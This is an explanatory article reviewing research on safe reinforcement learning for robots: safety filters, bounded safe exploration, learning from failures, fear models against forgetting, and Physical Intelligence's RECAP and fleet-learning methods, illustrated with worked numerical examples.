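Wu and colleagues recommend keeping the safety filter on after training. Their four-legged robots played a game in which each had to reach the other's end of a small field, and a robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. They first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to force the robot into an accident. Then they trained the playing policy with the filter on. Because the same filter stays on in matches, the policy can learn to make good use of it. In simulation, this method had a higher win rate than eight other safe learning methods.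 Their robot also played against a person, while robots trained with some of the other methods fell, ran off the field or bumped into their opponent.

### Where the filter's model is wrong

The filter's guarantee holds only if its model of the robot is right. The wall example assumes the robot can change speed instantly. If it can only slow down by 0.4 metres per second each second, a robot that starts braking 1 m from the wall at 1 metre per second will still be moving at about 0.45 metres per second when it hits the wall. The measured distance to the wall also has to be right. If the camera overestimates it by 0.3 m, the filter still allows the robot to move at 0.3 metres per second when it reaches the wall.

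A barrier also protects only against the danger it measures. The humanoid's obstacle barrier depends on the robot's distance from the obstacle, not its balance, so the robot could brake correctly and still fall over. Other measures of danger have similar gaps. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026), a four-legged robot called ANYmal-D got extra practice in situations where a model predicted more danger. This reduced its lower-leg collisions by 63% but didn't necessarily reduce foot scuffs, which the measure of danger left out.

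Even a filter that works perfectly can leave a robot stuck. Suppose the goal is directly behind a pillar and the policy always heads straight for it. The filter removes the forward movement, and because the policy's command has no sideways part, the robot stands in front of the pillar forever. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) list unwanted resting points like this one and endless loops among the side effects of filters. They adjust the controller and the filter together so that the robot no longer settles in the wrong place. Their method covers only linear models of movement, and walking is much more complicated.

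### Looking for a better gait without falling

As the cautious catwalk robot suggests, a robot that avoids every risk may never discover a better way to walk. In theory, this doesn't have to happen. Wu and colleagues cite a proof that a perfect filter doesn't worsen a single robot's long-run performance, because it blocks only the actions that would make an accident possible and so always leaves the best safe gait available.

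In practice, safety filters usually block more actions than they need to. One common type lets the robot go only where a backup controller could still save it, so a weak backup controller makes the safe area small. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to enlarge that area by training an additional backup policy.

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), the robot starts with a safe but mediocre policy and acts less cautiously as it gathers data. Before each action, the program adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm still to come if the robot takes that action and then returns to the starting policy. If the total reaches a set limit, the robot uses the starting policy instead.

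Suppose the budget is 10 and the robot has already used 4. The program estimates that an action will use another 4 and adds 3 for uncertainty. The total of 11 exceeds the budget, so the robot uses the old policy instead. After more practice, the amount added for uncertainty shrinks to 1, which brings the total to 9, and the robot can try the action.

The new policy also practises inside a learned model of the robot and its surroundings, where nothing can break. Each practice run ends when the robot would have had to switch to the old policy, and the new policy is credited with a cautious estimate of the reward the old one would earn from there. The new policy therefore learns to avoid the switch only where it can earn more reward without it. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the robot stays within its budget throughout training and its policy approaches the best one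 allowed.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses many slightly different models of the robot. A new policy has to stay within the budget in all of them. It also has to visit situations where the models' predictions are uncertain, unless the policy that looks best already does so. The search ends when no safe policy would teach the robot enough to be worth trying.

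They tested this on a small remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a pile of tyres and began learning from recordings of earlier drives. The car improved on its starting policy and kept its collisions within the limit, while a version that relied on the average of its models had more harmful collisions during training. The proof applies to a different kind of model from the neural networks in the car, so it doesn't strictly cover this test.

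Both proofs require a starting policy that is already safe and a bound on how wrong the initial model can be. Both limit expected harm, so, like Ha and colleagues' constraint, they could still allow a rare bad fall. Vignola and colleagues point out that their method needs somebody to reset the robot between attempts, and they leave limits that apply at each moment to future work.

Their proof also only partly answers the worry about better gaits. It guarantees a nearly optimal policy among those that the robot can reach through a series of small, safe changes. A robot that starts with a slow walk will keep walking if every gradual change from walking to running passes through gaits that make it fall too often.

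## Learning from collisions and failed attempts without copying them

Limits, recovery policies and filters make accidents rarer, but a robot that practises still bumps into things, drops them and falls over. Each failed attempt goes into its record, and engineers have to decide how the robot should learn from it. A failure shows where the danger is but not what to do instead. A robot that imitates everything in the record learns to repeat the collisions, but deleting them also removes the evidence of what to avoid, as in the example of the broken cups.

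Leaving failures out of the training data can also weaken a safety filter. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a filter that uses a neural network to estimate how dangerous each action is. If that network learns only from a cautious policy that never grasps a bag, it gets little training on what happens when a robot drags the bag along a table, but the filter has to check such actions once the robot starts work.

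### Collisions train the forecasts, successes train the policy

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, use data from successful attempts and collisions for different purposes. Their robot has to reach a goal without a map, using a laser scanner, its own speed, and the distance and direction of the goal. It gets a bonus for arriving, a penalty for colliding, and a small reward for getting closer. To collect the data, they used a policy from earlier work to drive a simulated robot around a cluttered room. The robot learned from 200,000 recorded steps, nine from successful attempts for every one from a collision, without any further practice.

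The value estimates train on both kinds of data. The policy trains only on the successful attempts, and it copies each action with a strength of

weight = e^(β × advantage)

where β is 1 and the advantage comes from the value estimates. Collisions therefore affect the policy only by changing which successes it copies.

Suppose the successful attempts include two ways through a doorway, one down the middle and one that skims the frame, and both earned 10. Now suppose the record also shows that a quarter of all the attempts that skimmed the frame hit it and earned −10. The value of skimming drops to 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5. If the estimate for standing in front of the doorway is 8, the weights change like this:

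| | Middle of the doorway | Skimming the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Value, from successes only | 10 | 10 |
| Weight, from successes only | 1 | 1 |
| Value, with collisions included | 10 | 5 |
| Weight, with collisions included | 7.4 | 0.05 |

The policy now copies the middle route about 150 times as strongly, and it has never copied a collision.

If the policy also trains on the collisions, it can copy the actions that led to them, even though bad actions are meant to get small weights. This happens because the advantage compares an action only with others in the same situation. If the robot entered some corner only in attempts that ended in a collision, the estimate for the whole corner is low, and the actions that led to the collision look average there. Their advantage is about 0, so the policy copies them with a weight of about 1.

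Wang and colleagues compared four ways of learning in three simulated rooms, with 50 navigation tasks per room and three trials per task. Attempts that neither succeeded nor collided ran out of time.

| Training method | Success | Collisions | Collisions in the hardest room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation of successes | 82.2% | 13.1% | 30.7% |
| Weighted imitation, all data mixed together | 80.8% | 14.8% | 32.4% |
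| Weighted imitation, successes only | 83.3% | 12.3% | 27.4% |
| Collisions train only the value estimates | 85.3% | 10.9% | 25.3% |

The methods ranked in the order the argument predicts, and the last method had the fewest collisions in every room. But the differences are small. It had 49 collisions in 450 attempts, compared with 59 for plain imitation, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Its lead over weighted imitation of successes is 1.4 percentage points, less than the variation between runs.

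Some of the improvement over mixed data may come from using a smaller share of collisions. Collisions made up 10% of the record, but Wang and colleagues limited them to 1.5% of the data in each update of the value estimates, or about 4 steps out of 256, to keep the robot from becoming too cautious.

Wang and colleagues then tested the policies on two physical robots, a wheeled Turtlebot2 and a four-legged Unitree Go2. The policy that used collisions only for its value estimates reached its goals without hitting anything and avoided a pedestrian who appeared suddenly. With the other policies, the robots hit obstacles or got stuck. The paper shows these results as drawn paths and videos and doesn't count attempts, so they are better evidence that the policy works outside the simulator than that it is safer than the others.

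The policy still has no example to follow in places that only the failed attempts reached. *FAR* (2026), short for failure-aware retry, has the robot try again after a failure. If the retry succeeds, it becomes an example of what to do where the policy used to fail. The failed attempts still help to train the value estimates. The commercial model in the next section instead labels the actions in its mixed data with their advantage.

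### Predicting a failure a few steps ahead

Wang and colleagues' robot had finished learning before it entered a real room. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) studied robot arms that keep practising in the real world. They wanted to prevent failures that a person has to deal with, such as a broken glass or an object the arm has pushed out of reach.

An operator first steers the arm by remote control to record three kinds of demonstration:

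- Task demonstrations show the arm doing the job, and train the task policy.
- Recovery demonstrations show it avoiding or backing out of a near-failure, and train a recovery policy.
- Failure demonstrations show it running into the failures it is likely to meet in practice. Together with the task demonstrations, they train a world model, which is a network that predicts what will happen next.

The recovery demonstrations supply what a collision record lacks, which is an example of the right thing to do near danger.

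Before each action, the world model simulates the next few steps of the task policy and adds up the predicted failures:

risk = c₀ + γ × c₁ + γ² × c₂ + …

Each c is the predicted failure signal at one step, close to 0 if the step looks safe and close to 1 if it looks like a failure. γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. If the risk exceeds a set limit, the recovery policy acts instead.

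Suppose the arm is pushing a glass towards a wall, γ is 0.9 and the limit is 0.3. If the predictions for the next three steps are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, the risk is 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58, and the recovery policy takes over. If the last prediction is 0.1 instead, the risk is 0.17, and the arm keeps pushing.

The task policy keeps learning from data that include the recovery actions. Li, Lei and colleagues prove that this speeds up improvement if the recovery policy is reliable and if safe actions have a higher advantage than risky ones. The second condition fails when the reward favours a dangerous shortcut, as with the arm that saved thirty steps by swinging a cup past somebody's face.

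In simulation, the method had 43.6% fewer failed attempts on average than the same learning method without protection. Li, Lei and colleagues also replaced parts of it to see what mattered. The table shows the number of attempts with a failure during a million steps of practice:

| Task | Full method | Simpler danger estimate, no look-ahead | Recovery by planning, no recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
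| Push a puck inside a boundary | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Hit a ball into a goal | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object around a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push an object past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

Both parts helped most with the rolling ball. On the vase task, the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Even the full method failed hundreds or thousands of times, which would be far too many with real glass.

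They also fine-tuned the same starting policy with three standard methods that cap the expected harm. All three ended with much lower returns on every task, possibly because the training moved the policy away from what it had learned from the demonstrations.

On a physical Franka arm, Li, Lei and colleagues ran 50 practice attempts on each of three tasks: pushing an object around a wall without touching it, pushing an object past a flower that a person kept moving, and kicking a ball across uneven turf without letting it roll out of bounds. The method reduced the number of steps spent in failure by 73.1%. By this measure, one long collision counts for more than several brief ones, so the number of times a person had to intervene may have dropped by more or less than that.

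They also report that the policy's return was 11.3% higher on average after practice than before. By the same calculation, the unprotected method improved by about 15%, having started with lower returns on all three tasks. The safer robot finished ahead on two tasks and slightly behind on the third. The protection doesn't seem to have reduced performance much, but these figures don't show that it sped up learning.

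The demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes per task, including the time an operator spent deliberately steering the arm into failures. The world model can only be expected to predict failures similar to those. The world model and the recovery policy stay fixed during practice because there are too few real failures to train on, so a weak recovery policy does not improve. *SafeExplorer* describes how this can lead to a robot that keeps returning to dangerous situations, keeps failing to recover, and never learns to avoid those situations by itself.

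### One bit per attempt

Collecting demonstrations of failure takes work, but many training programs already record whether each attempt ended in failure. In *Arrive and Survive*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) show how a robot can learn from that single bit. Their method, Safe-CRL, builds on contrastive reinforcement learning, which doesn't need a hand-written reward. The program trains a network to give a high score to an action paired with a place the robot reached later in the same attempt, and low scores to the same action paired with places from other attempts. The policy then learns to choose actions that score highly for its given goal.

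The usual version handles falls badly because there are no later places to pair with after a fall, so the method spreads full credit over the places before it. A lunge that reaches the goal but ends in a fall can get as much credit as a steady walk that reaches it and stays there. Early in training, when most attempts are short and end in a fall, the robot can get stuck repeating them.

Li, Duan and colleagues call the missing quantity survival mass. For an action after which the robot lasts L more steps, it is

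survival mass = 1 − γ^L

with γ = 0.99. A second network learns to estimate it from the bit. For each stored action, the program draws a random number of steps, 100 on average, and checks whether the robot had failed by then. The network learns to predict the chance that it had not. The program then adds the logarithm of this estimate to the score, which is itself a logarithm, so this is the same as multiplying by the chance of survival. Here is an example with made-up scores:

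| | Lunge, then a fall after 10 steps | Walk that lasts 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Score for reaching the goal | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Survival mass | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Logarithm of survival mass | −2.35 | −0.01 |
| Corrected score | 0.65 | 1.99 |

With the correction, the policy learns to walk instead of lunging. Safe-CRL also gives short attempts less weight when it trains the scoring network, but this made little difference on its own.

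Li, Duan and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated tasks, in which they made the ground slippery for the walking robots and weakened the humanoid's joints. Each attempt lasted up to 1,000 steps. These are four of the tasks, with the results of the usual method first and Safe-CRL second:

| Task | Steps before failure or time limit | Steps spent at the goal | Attempts that reached the goal |
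|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, open ground | 422 → 911 | 277 → 684 | 87% → 81% |
| Four-legged robot, cross-shaped maze | 426 → 785 | 216 → 314 | 56% → 46% |
| Humanoid, open ground | 146 → 386 | 22 → 266 | 61% → 79% |
| Humanoid, large course with pitfalls | 112 → 647 | 8 → 474 | 31% → 67% |

On all 12 tasks, Safe-CRL lasted longer and spent more time at the goal, though the gain in time at the goal was small on three of them. On five tasks, all with the four-legged robot, it reached the goal in fewer of its attempts. This trade-off suits a robot that has to stay at its post, but not one that only has to deliver something once.

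A robot can learn from the bit how long it tends to last after an action, and this was enough for the simulated robots to slow down between hazards and take detours around them. The bit doesn't record what went wrong or how serious it was, so a fall onto a mat and a fall down a staircase both count as one failure. It also leaves out any harm that doesn't end the attempt. In the maze tasks, for example, touching a wall didn't count as a failure, so the bit gave the robot no reason to avoid scraping along it.

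Li, Duan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that the method doesn't help the robot explore. They didn't test it on hardware. Like SAFEL, the method needs actual failures before it can learn anything, and even after training, the humanoid on open ground lasted only 386 steps on average.

### How a robot unlearns a danger

A robot that learns from its own failures has fewer of them to learn from as it improves. Many learning programs store recent steps and train on small random batches of them. Suppose the store holds 10,000 steps. Early in training, 500 of them might come from failures, so a batch of 32 contains one or two on average. Once the robot has learned to avoid the danger, perhaps only 2 steps in the store come from failures, and only about one batch in 156 contains any.

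The network uses the same weights for its estimates of both safe and dangerous places, so each update on safe experience can shift its estimate for the hazard, and little data is left to correct it. Eventually the network may rate the hazard as attractive again, which leads to the same cycle of harm and relearning that can occur with SAFEL's decision tree.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates this with a simple game. A player on a hill can step left or right and earns more reward the higher it stands, but it falls off if it goes too far to the right. The best strategy is to climb to a certain point and then turn back. A deep Q-network, a standard method that uses a neural network to estimate the return from each possible action, learned this strategy quickly. With further training it degraded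 to always stepping right, because the reward rises all the way to the edge.

Storing every step would not solve the problem, because failures would still become a tiny share of the data. A bigger penalty would not solve it either, because the penalty has no effect once it has dropped out of the training data.

### The intrinsic fear correction

Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model F, which estimates the chance that a situation will lead to a catastrophe within a fixed number of steps, called the fear radius. After a catastrophe, the program puts the last few situations before it in a danger store and the earlier ones in a safe store. The fear model trains on equal numbers from both, so situations that led to a catastrophe remain half of its training data however rare catastrophes become.

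An ordinary Q-network moves its estimate for an action towards the reward r plus the best estimate available in the next situation, s′. With intrinsic fear, the target is

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ × F(s′)

where a′ stands for the actions available in s′, and λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. In the hill game, λ was 40 and a step earned at most 1. If the fear model gives a 10% chance of a fall, the correction is −4, which easily outweighs the extra reward from standing a little higher. The penalty applies before any fall happens, and it doesn't depend on how recently the player last fell.

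With this correction, the player in the hill game stopped falling after at most 14 attempts. The method also balanced a pole on a moving cart much better than the plain network did, but only with a large enough fear radius. With a radius of 5 steps, the program went millions of steps without failing in some runs and kept failing in others. In the runs that kept failing, the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues used a radius of 20 instead.

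The results on video games were less clear. In Asteroids, the method scored higher and lost fewer lives. In Seaquest, it scored higher but lost lives about as often, perhaps because the game's rewards made it worth trading lives for points.

Fear can also make a robot worse at its job. Lipton and colleagues prove that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and the fear model is perfect, the correction lowers the average reward by at most λ × ε, where ε is the share of time that the best policy spends near danger. With λ = 0.5, which they used for the video games, a robot that needs to be near danger 2% of the time loses at most 0.01 per step. A robot that works beside people and counts as near danger half the time could lose up to 0.25. The method therefore suits hazards that a good robot rarely needs to approach.

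### What later work found

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, found the same forgetting in the video game Pong. They declared a zone at the bottom of the screen off limits and set the penalty for entering it higher than anything the program could earn in a game. The program still never stopped entering the zone completely. To find out why, they took a program that had mastered the game and measured how often it tried to enter, with and without further learning:

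| How the program chose its moves | Attempts per 1,000 games, still learning | Attempts per 1,000 games, learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its probabilities | 12 | 3 |
| Always the most probable move | 79 | 0 |

Random moves alone can't explain the attempts at forbidden moves, because a program that always took its most probable move made even more of them while it was learning. During further training, the probability of a forbidden move swung between one in a billion and three in ten. Switching off learning stops the forgetting but also stops the program from improving. Li, Lei and colleagues accept part of this trade-off by keeping the world model and recovery policy fixed while the arm practises.

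Storing failures separately has become a common remedy. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) recommends sampling more often from the unsafe part of the store and correcting for the resulting bias. It also recommends turning the predicted chance of a catastrophe into an extra reward signal, much as Lipton and colleagues did. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) use two stores, mixed in a fixed ratio, for a simulated four-legged robot. Their network predicts whether the robot will stay up for a set time, and a filter adjusts its movements when the prediction drops. The robot coped with pushes and uneven ground better than one trained without the filter.

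How far ahead the network looked also mattered. Half a second worked best overall, while a full second tended to make the filter too cautious. The main experiments varied this horizon but not the storage, so they don't show how much the separate store of failures contributed.

Replaying failures more often may not be enough. Lipton and colleagues tried this with a Q-network that had no fear model, and it did no better. They suspect that the robot also needs to learn about the situations near a catastrophe. A fear model labels all the situations leading up to a fall as dangerous, which warns the robot while it can still turn back.

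Forgetting gets worse when the robot's surroundings change. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) found that current safe learning methods forget a lot there, and that methods designed to prevent forgetting often break safety limits. One of the better compromises combined a safety penalty with elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to the network weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. In one set of tests it had the fewest safety violations and the second-lowest forgetting, but earned less reward.

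Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to teach a simulated agent to avoid danger without having to fail first. They gave it a few example image sequences of a danger and a memory network that compares what the agent sees with those examples. The closer the match, the larger the penalty. The agent learned to avoid a fatal outcome that its environment did not penalize. Because the penalty comes from stored examples and not from the agent's own recent failures, it shouldn't fade as those failures become rare. But the result depends on the threshold at which the fear response switches on, and at some settings the agent's avoidance resembled an anxiety disorder.

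## A commercial model that practises on the job

The navigation robot in the previous section never copied its collisions, because its policy was trained only on successful attempts. Physical Intelligence, a US start-up that makes general models for robots, instead trains its policy on both good and bad attempts and labels each action so that the policy learns the difference.

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies") to train a vision-language-action model, a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model, also called π∗0.6, controlled a robot with two arms and three cameras, setting its joints and grippers 50 times a second. The robot practised making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes.

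### The training loop

RECAP starts from demonstrations and then alternates between practice and training:

1. Amin and colleagues train a value function and a policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and kinds of robot.
2. They fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso, so that it is good enough to practise.
3. The robot practises. It makes some attempts alone, and in others an operator watches and takes over when it makes a mistake.
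4. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure.
5. The value function trains on all the data for that task so far.
6. A program uses the value function to label each action.
7. The policy trains on the labelled actions, and the robot returns to step 3.

In each round, the policy and the value function start again from the general versions made in step 1, because Amin and colleagues found that this prevents them from drifting. The researchers also keep all the data from earlier rounds, so an early failure stays in the record, unlike in the programs that forgot a danger once recent safe experience had replaced the record of it.

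### One good attempt and one bad one

The reward has three parts:

- 0 on the last step if the attempt succeeds
- −C on the last step if it fails, where C is a large constant
- −1 on every other step

The return from any moment onwards is therefore minus the number of steps left if the attempt succeeds, and a large negative number if it fails.

Here are two made-up espresso attempts. To keep the numbers small, the example uses seconds instead of steps and a penalty for failure equal to that for 1,000 seconds. In both, the robot picks up the portafilter, the metal basket with a handle that holds the ground coffee, after 30 seconds. In the first, it serves the coffee after 150 seconds. In the second, it grasps the portafilter at an angle and drops it after 90 seconds.

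| Time | Return still to come, successful attempt | Return still to come, failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | −150 | −1,090 |
| 30 s | −120 | −1,060 |
| 60 s | −90 | −1,030 |
| 90 s | −60 | −1,000 |
| 150 s | 0 | |

The value function learns to predict these returns from the camera images and the instruction. If nine out of ten attempts succeed, its estimate just before the grasp is 0.9 × (−120) + 0.1 × (−1,060) = −214. Suppose 95% of attempts succeed after a straight grasp and 60% after a crooked one. A second later, the estimate is −166 for a straight grasp and −495 for a crooked one.

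During practice on a task, Amin and colleagues calculate the advantage over the next 50 steps, which is one second:

advantage = reward during that second + estimate at the end − estimate at the start

- straight grasp: −1 − 166 + 214 = +47
- crooked grasp: −1 − 495 + 214 = −282

The crooked grasp gets a bad score a minute before the portafilter falls. Physical Intelligence's post *π∗0.6* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a bad grasp makes the portafilter hard to insert later.

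The scores also separate good actions from bad ones within an attempt. A straight grasp gets +47 even if the robot spills the coffee later, and a crooked grasp gets −282 even if the attempt succeeds.

### From a number to a text label

The program turns each advantage into a short text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the actions from practice count as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, they raised it so that only about 10% did.

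The label doesn't record the size of the advantage, so a second of hesitation, at −1, gets the same label as the crooked grasp, at −282. The threshold also moves with the data. If the robot handled the cups roughly in every attempt, about 40% of its actions would still be labelled positive.

The policy receives the label as extra text just before it produces a movement. During training, the program leaves the label out 30% of the time, so the policy also learns how the robot behaves on average. When the robot is working, the program always supplies "Advantage: positive". The value function doesn't have to run then, so the robot reacts as fast as it did before.

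The effect of the label follows from Bayes' rule:

probability with the positive label = usual probability × (share of that action's examples labelled positive ÷ share of all examples labelled positive)

Suppose the robot grasps straight 86% of the time. Its imperfect value function labels 60% of the straight grasps and 10% of the crooked ones positive, which is 53% of all grasps. The probability of a crooked grasp then falls from 14% to 14% × (10 ÷ 53), or 2.6%.

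Amin and colleagues can strengthen the effect by raising the ratio in brackets to a power, β:

| | Straight grasp | Crooked grasp |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 86% | 14% |
| Positive label | 97.4% | 2.6% |
| Positive label, β = 2 | 99.5% | 0.5% |

They leave β at 1 by default. They sometimes use values between 1.5 and 2.5, but warn that high values can make movements too aggressive.

### Why the bad data stay in

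Deleting the bad actions would also keep the policy from copying them, but Physical Intelligence argues that large models generalise best from a lot of data. The navigation robot's training gave bad actions small weights instead, which Amin and colleagues regard as a kind of filtering that also wastes much of the data.

Amin and colleagues compared the approaches on T-shirts and shorts, using the same practice data for each. Weighted copying succeeded reasonably often but made the robot much slower. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that directly raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage, was stable only with very small updates and didn't perform well. RECAP folded the most items per hour by a wide margin. In the later conference version of the paper, they also tested RECAP without the robot's unassisted attempts, and it did worse.

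The drawback is that the policy still learns the bad movements, and only the label keeps it from using them. If the value function wrongly rates a bad movement as good, the policy learns to produce it when given the label for good movements.

### Corrections that always count as good

When an operator takes over, the program labels all the operator's actions as positive, whatever the value function estimates. Amin and colleagues chose this rule because they wanted the policy to treat corrections as examples to follow. The rule probably also protects careful rescues. An operator who slowly steadies a tilting cup loses time, so a value function based on time might mark the rescue as negative.

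The rule assumes that experts make good corrections, but Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators don't always find the best movement and that taking over can disrupt the task. They therefore use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes, and leave speed and fine detail to the robot's own practice. They collected no corrections for T-shirts and shorts, because the robot had become almost as fast as the expert and was hard to correct.

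Under this rule, the robot also learns the operator's bad habits. If the operator always sets the cup down close to the edge of the counter, the robot learns that this is the right place for it. The next section describes methods in which the robot learns something different from a takeover.

### What practice achieved

Amin and colleagues tested four tasks, plus a special version of the laundry task. People judged each attempt on several criteria, such as the quality of the fold, and a program combined their judgements into a single result, success or failure.

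| Task | What counted as success | Time limit | Practice attempts alone | Practice attempts with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | One item folded and stacked | 200 s | 600 | 0 |
| 11 kinds of laundry | A button-up shirt folded and stacked | 500 s | 450 | 287 |
| Espresso | A double shot served without a critical mistake | 200 s | 414 | 429 |
| Boxes | A flat sheet folded, labelled and placed in a crate | 600 s | 1,200 | 720 |

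The researchers compared the final model with two earlier models that had learned only by copying (π0.5 and π0.6), with π∗0.6 straight after its general training, and with π∗0.6 after further training on demonstrations of the task. The last comparison shows what practice added. On espresso and the 11 kinds of laundry, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

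The final model succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the 11 kinds of laundry, where the button-up shirt was one of the hardest items. On T-shirts and shorts, the success rate was already close to its maximum, so the 50% rise in successes per hour came mostly from speed. Box assembly got slower after the first round of practice, then its output doubled in the second. In most of the remaining box failures, the robot ran out of time.

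The robot also made espresso for 13 hours, folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. These runs are demonstrations, so the measured success rates above are better evidence of how reliable the robot is.

### Removing one fault

The special laundry test checked whether practice could remove a particular mistake. The robot had to fold one orange T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up. Every attempt started with the shirt lying flat in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it collar down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

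Amin and colleagues say in the main text that the robot learned this without any corrections, but their appendix lists 280 and 378 correction attempts for the same test, alongside about 1,000 attempts the robot made alone. So it is unclear whether the reward was enough by itself.

The test is still the clearest evidence that RECAP can remove a specific bad outcome. But it covered only one shirt in one starting position, and RECAP needed more than a thousand attempts. It also needed people who knew which fault to look for and could see it in the result. Many kinds of unsafe behaviour are not as easy to spot as a collar that faces down.

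### What the success label leaves out

In the espresso task, an attempt counts as a failure if the robot makes a critical mistake, such as dropping the portafilter or spilling the coffee. The value function learns from failures, so it also discourages the movements that tend to come before them. If fast turns often end in a spill, its estimate falls as soon as a fast turn begins.

The signal handles other events much less well:

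| Event | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| The robot hesitates for a second | −50 |
| The robot runs out of time | Failure |
| The robot spills hot coffee on somebody's hand | Failure, the same as running out of time |
| The robot forces the portafilter in and wears out the seal | None until the seal leaks |
| The robot swings the hot portafilter past somebody's face | None if it misses |

A near miss can have a positive advantage if it saves time, as with the cup that the arm swung past somebody's face. Suppose the robot is 150 seconds from finishing. A second of ordinary progress takes the estimate from −150 to −149, so the advantage is −1 − 149 + 150 = 0. If the swing saves two seconds, the estimate rises to −147 and the advantage is +2. With a threshold of +1, the swing is labelled "positive" and the careful route "negative". The program then prompts the model for "positive" actions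 whenever the robot works.

The constant C sets the penalty for failure, as in the broken cup example, and Amin and colleagues say only that it is large enough to give failed attempts low values.

RECAP should be less prone to the wrong-object failures that visual reward models amplified, because its human judges can easily see when the robot has, for example, opened the wrong drawer. But Amin and colleagues list the human work of labelling, correcting and resetting as a limitation, and point to earlier research on automating it. If a visual reward model replaced the judges, the problem could return.

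The RECAP paper says little about safety. It mentions that corrections can show the policy how to avoid catastrophic failures, but it reports success rates and successes per hour, not collisions, forces or near misses. RECAP also has no constraint separate from the reward. The arms may have force limits, but the learning rule doesn't depend on them.

The robot explores very little, which they describe as a weakness but which probably makes practice safer. It tries only the small variations that its own randomness produces, plus whatever operators show it, so it stays close to the behaviour in the demonstrations.

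### Fifteen minutes with an Ethernet plug

RECAP retrains a very large model, which took about 200 hours of computing on a high-end chip per round on average. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, also at Physical Intelligence, developed a faster method for the hardest few seconds of a task. They freeze the large model and train it beforehand to summarise what it has worked out about the scene in a short list of numbers, the RL token. A small actor network reads this summary and edits the movement that the large model proposes. A critic network scores the result, and the actor learns to maximise

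critic's score − β × (squared distance from the proposed movement)

An edit therefore has to bring enough benefit to justify its size. When Xu and colleagues removed this penalty, performance dropped more than with any other change. When they stopped showing the proposed movement to the actor, the robot eventually performed just as well but failed much more often while learning.

The robot practised driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a charger. A person decided when the small network should take over from the large model, stepped in if necessary, and labelled the outcome. Training used 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data per task. Success on the screw task rose from 20% to 65%, and the robot did the hardest part of each task up to three times faster.

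According to Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), the trained robot needed a median of 66 steps (about 1.3 seconds) to insert the Ethernet plug. Operators steering the robot by hand needed 146, and the large model alone needed 228. When the plug didn't go in at first, the robot pressed and wiggled it, which no operator had done in the demonstrations.

The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, discounted for delay to favour speed. Unlike RECAP's, it has no penalty for failing. A robot that bends the pins in the socket gets the same 0 as one that never finds the socket. Xu and colleagues don't report any damage from the wiggling, but the reward would not discourage wiggling that slowly wore out the socket.

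### Practice across a fleet

In RECAP, the model trains after the robots have practised. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead updated one shared policy while 16 two-armed robots were using it. The robots worked on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea, and reached an average success rate of 95%, typically after a few hours of real-world practice. Again, the robots received a reward of 1 for a success and 0 otherwise.

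Sharing a policy lets every robot benefit from one robot's experience, but it can also spread an unsafe shortcut. If the shortcut saves time on one robot and the attempt still counts as a success, the next update can pass it to the other 15.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a method that never copies the actions in a failed attempt. People still label each attempt and reset the scene, but they no longer give corrections once this stage of training starts. After a failure, a program does the following:

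1. It takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the end of the attempt.
2. It searches the fleet's successful attempts for the stretches that look most similar, and usually keeps the best ten.
3. It adds a second on either side of each stretch and makes the policy practise copying these stretches more often.

With 96 robots, success at packaging phones rose from 95 to 118 out of 120 attempts (79.2% to 98.3%) on robots that had supplied no training data. Final success rates across five tasks were between 93.3% and 99.2%.

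This rules out RECAP's risk of mistaking a failed action for a good one. But the three-second window is too short to catch a mistake like the crooked grasp. If the robot drops the portafilter a minute later, the program searches for examples of how to hold on to it, not of how to pick it up. The method also copies successful attempts however the robot succeeded, so a near miss in a successful attempt still becomes an example to follow.

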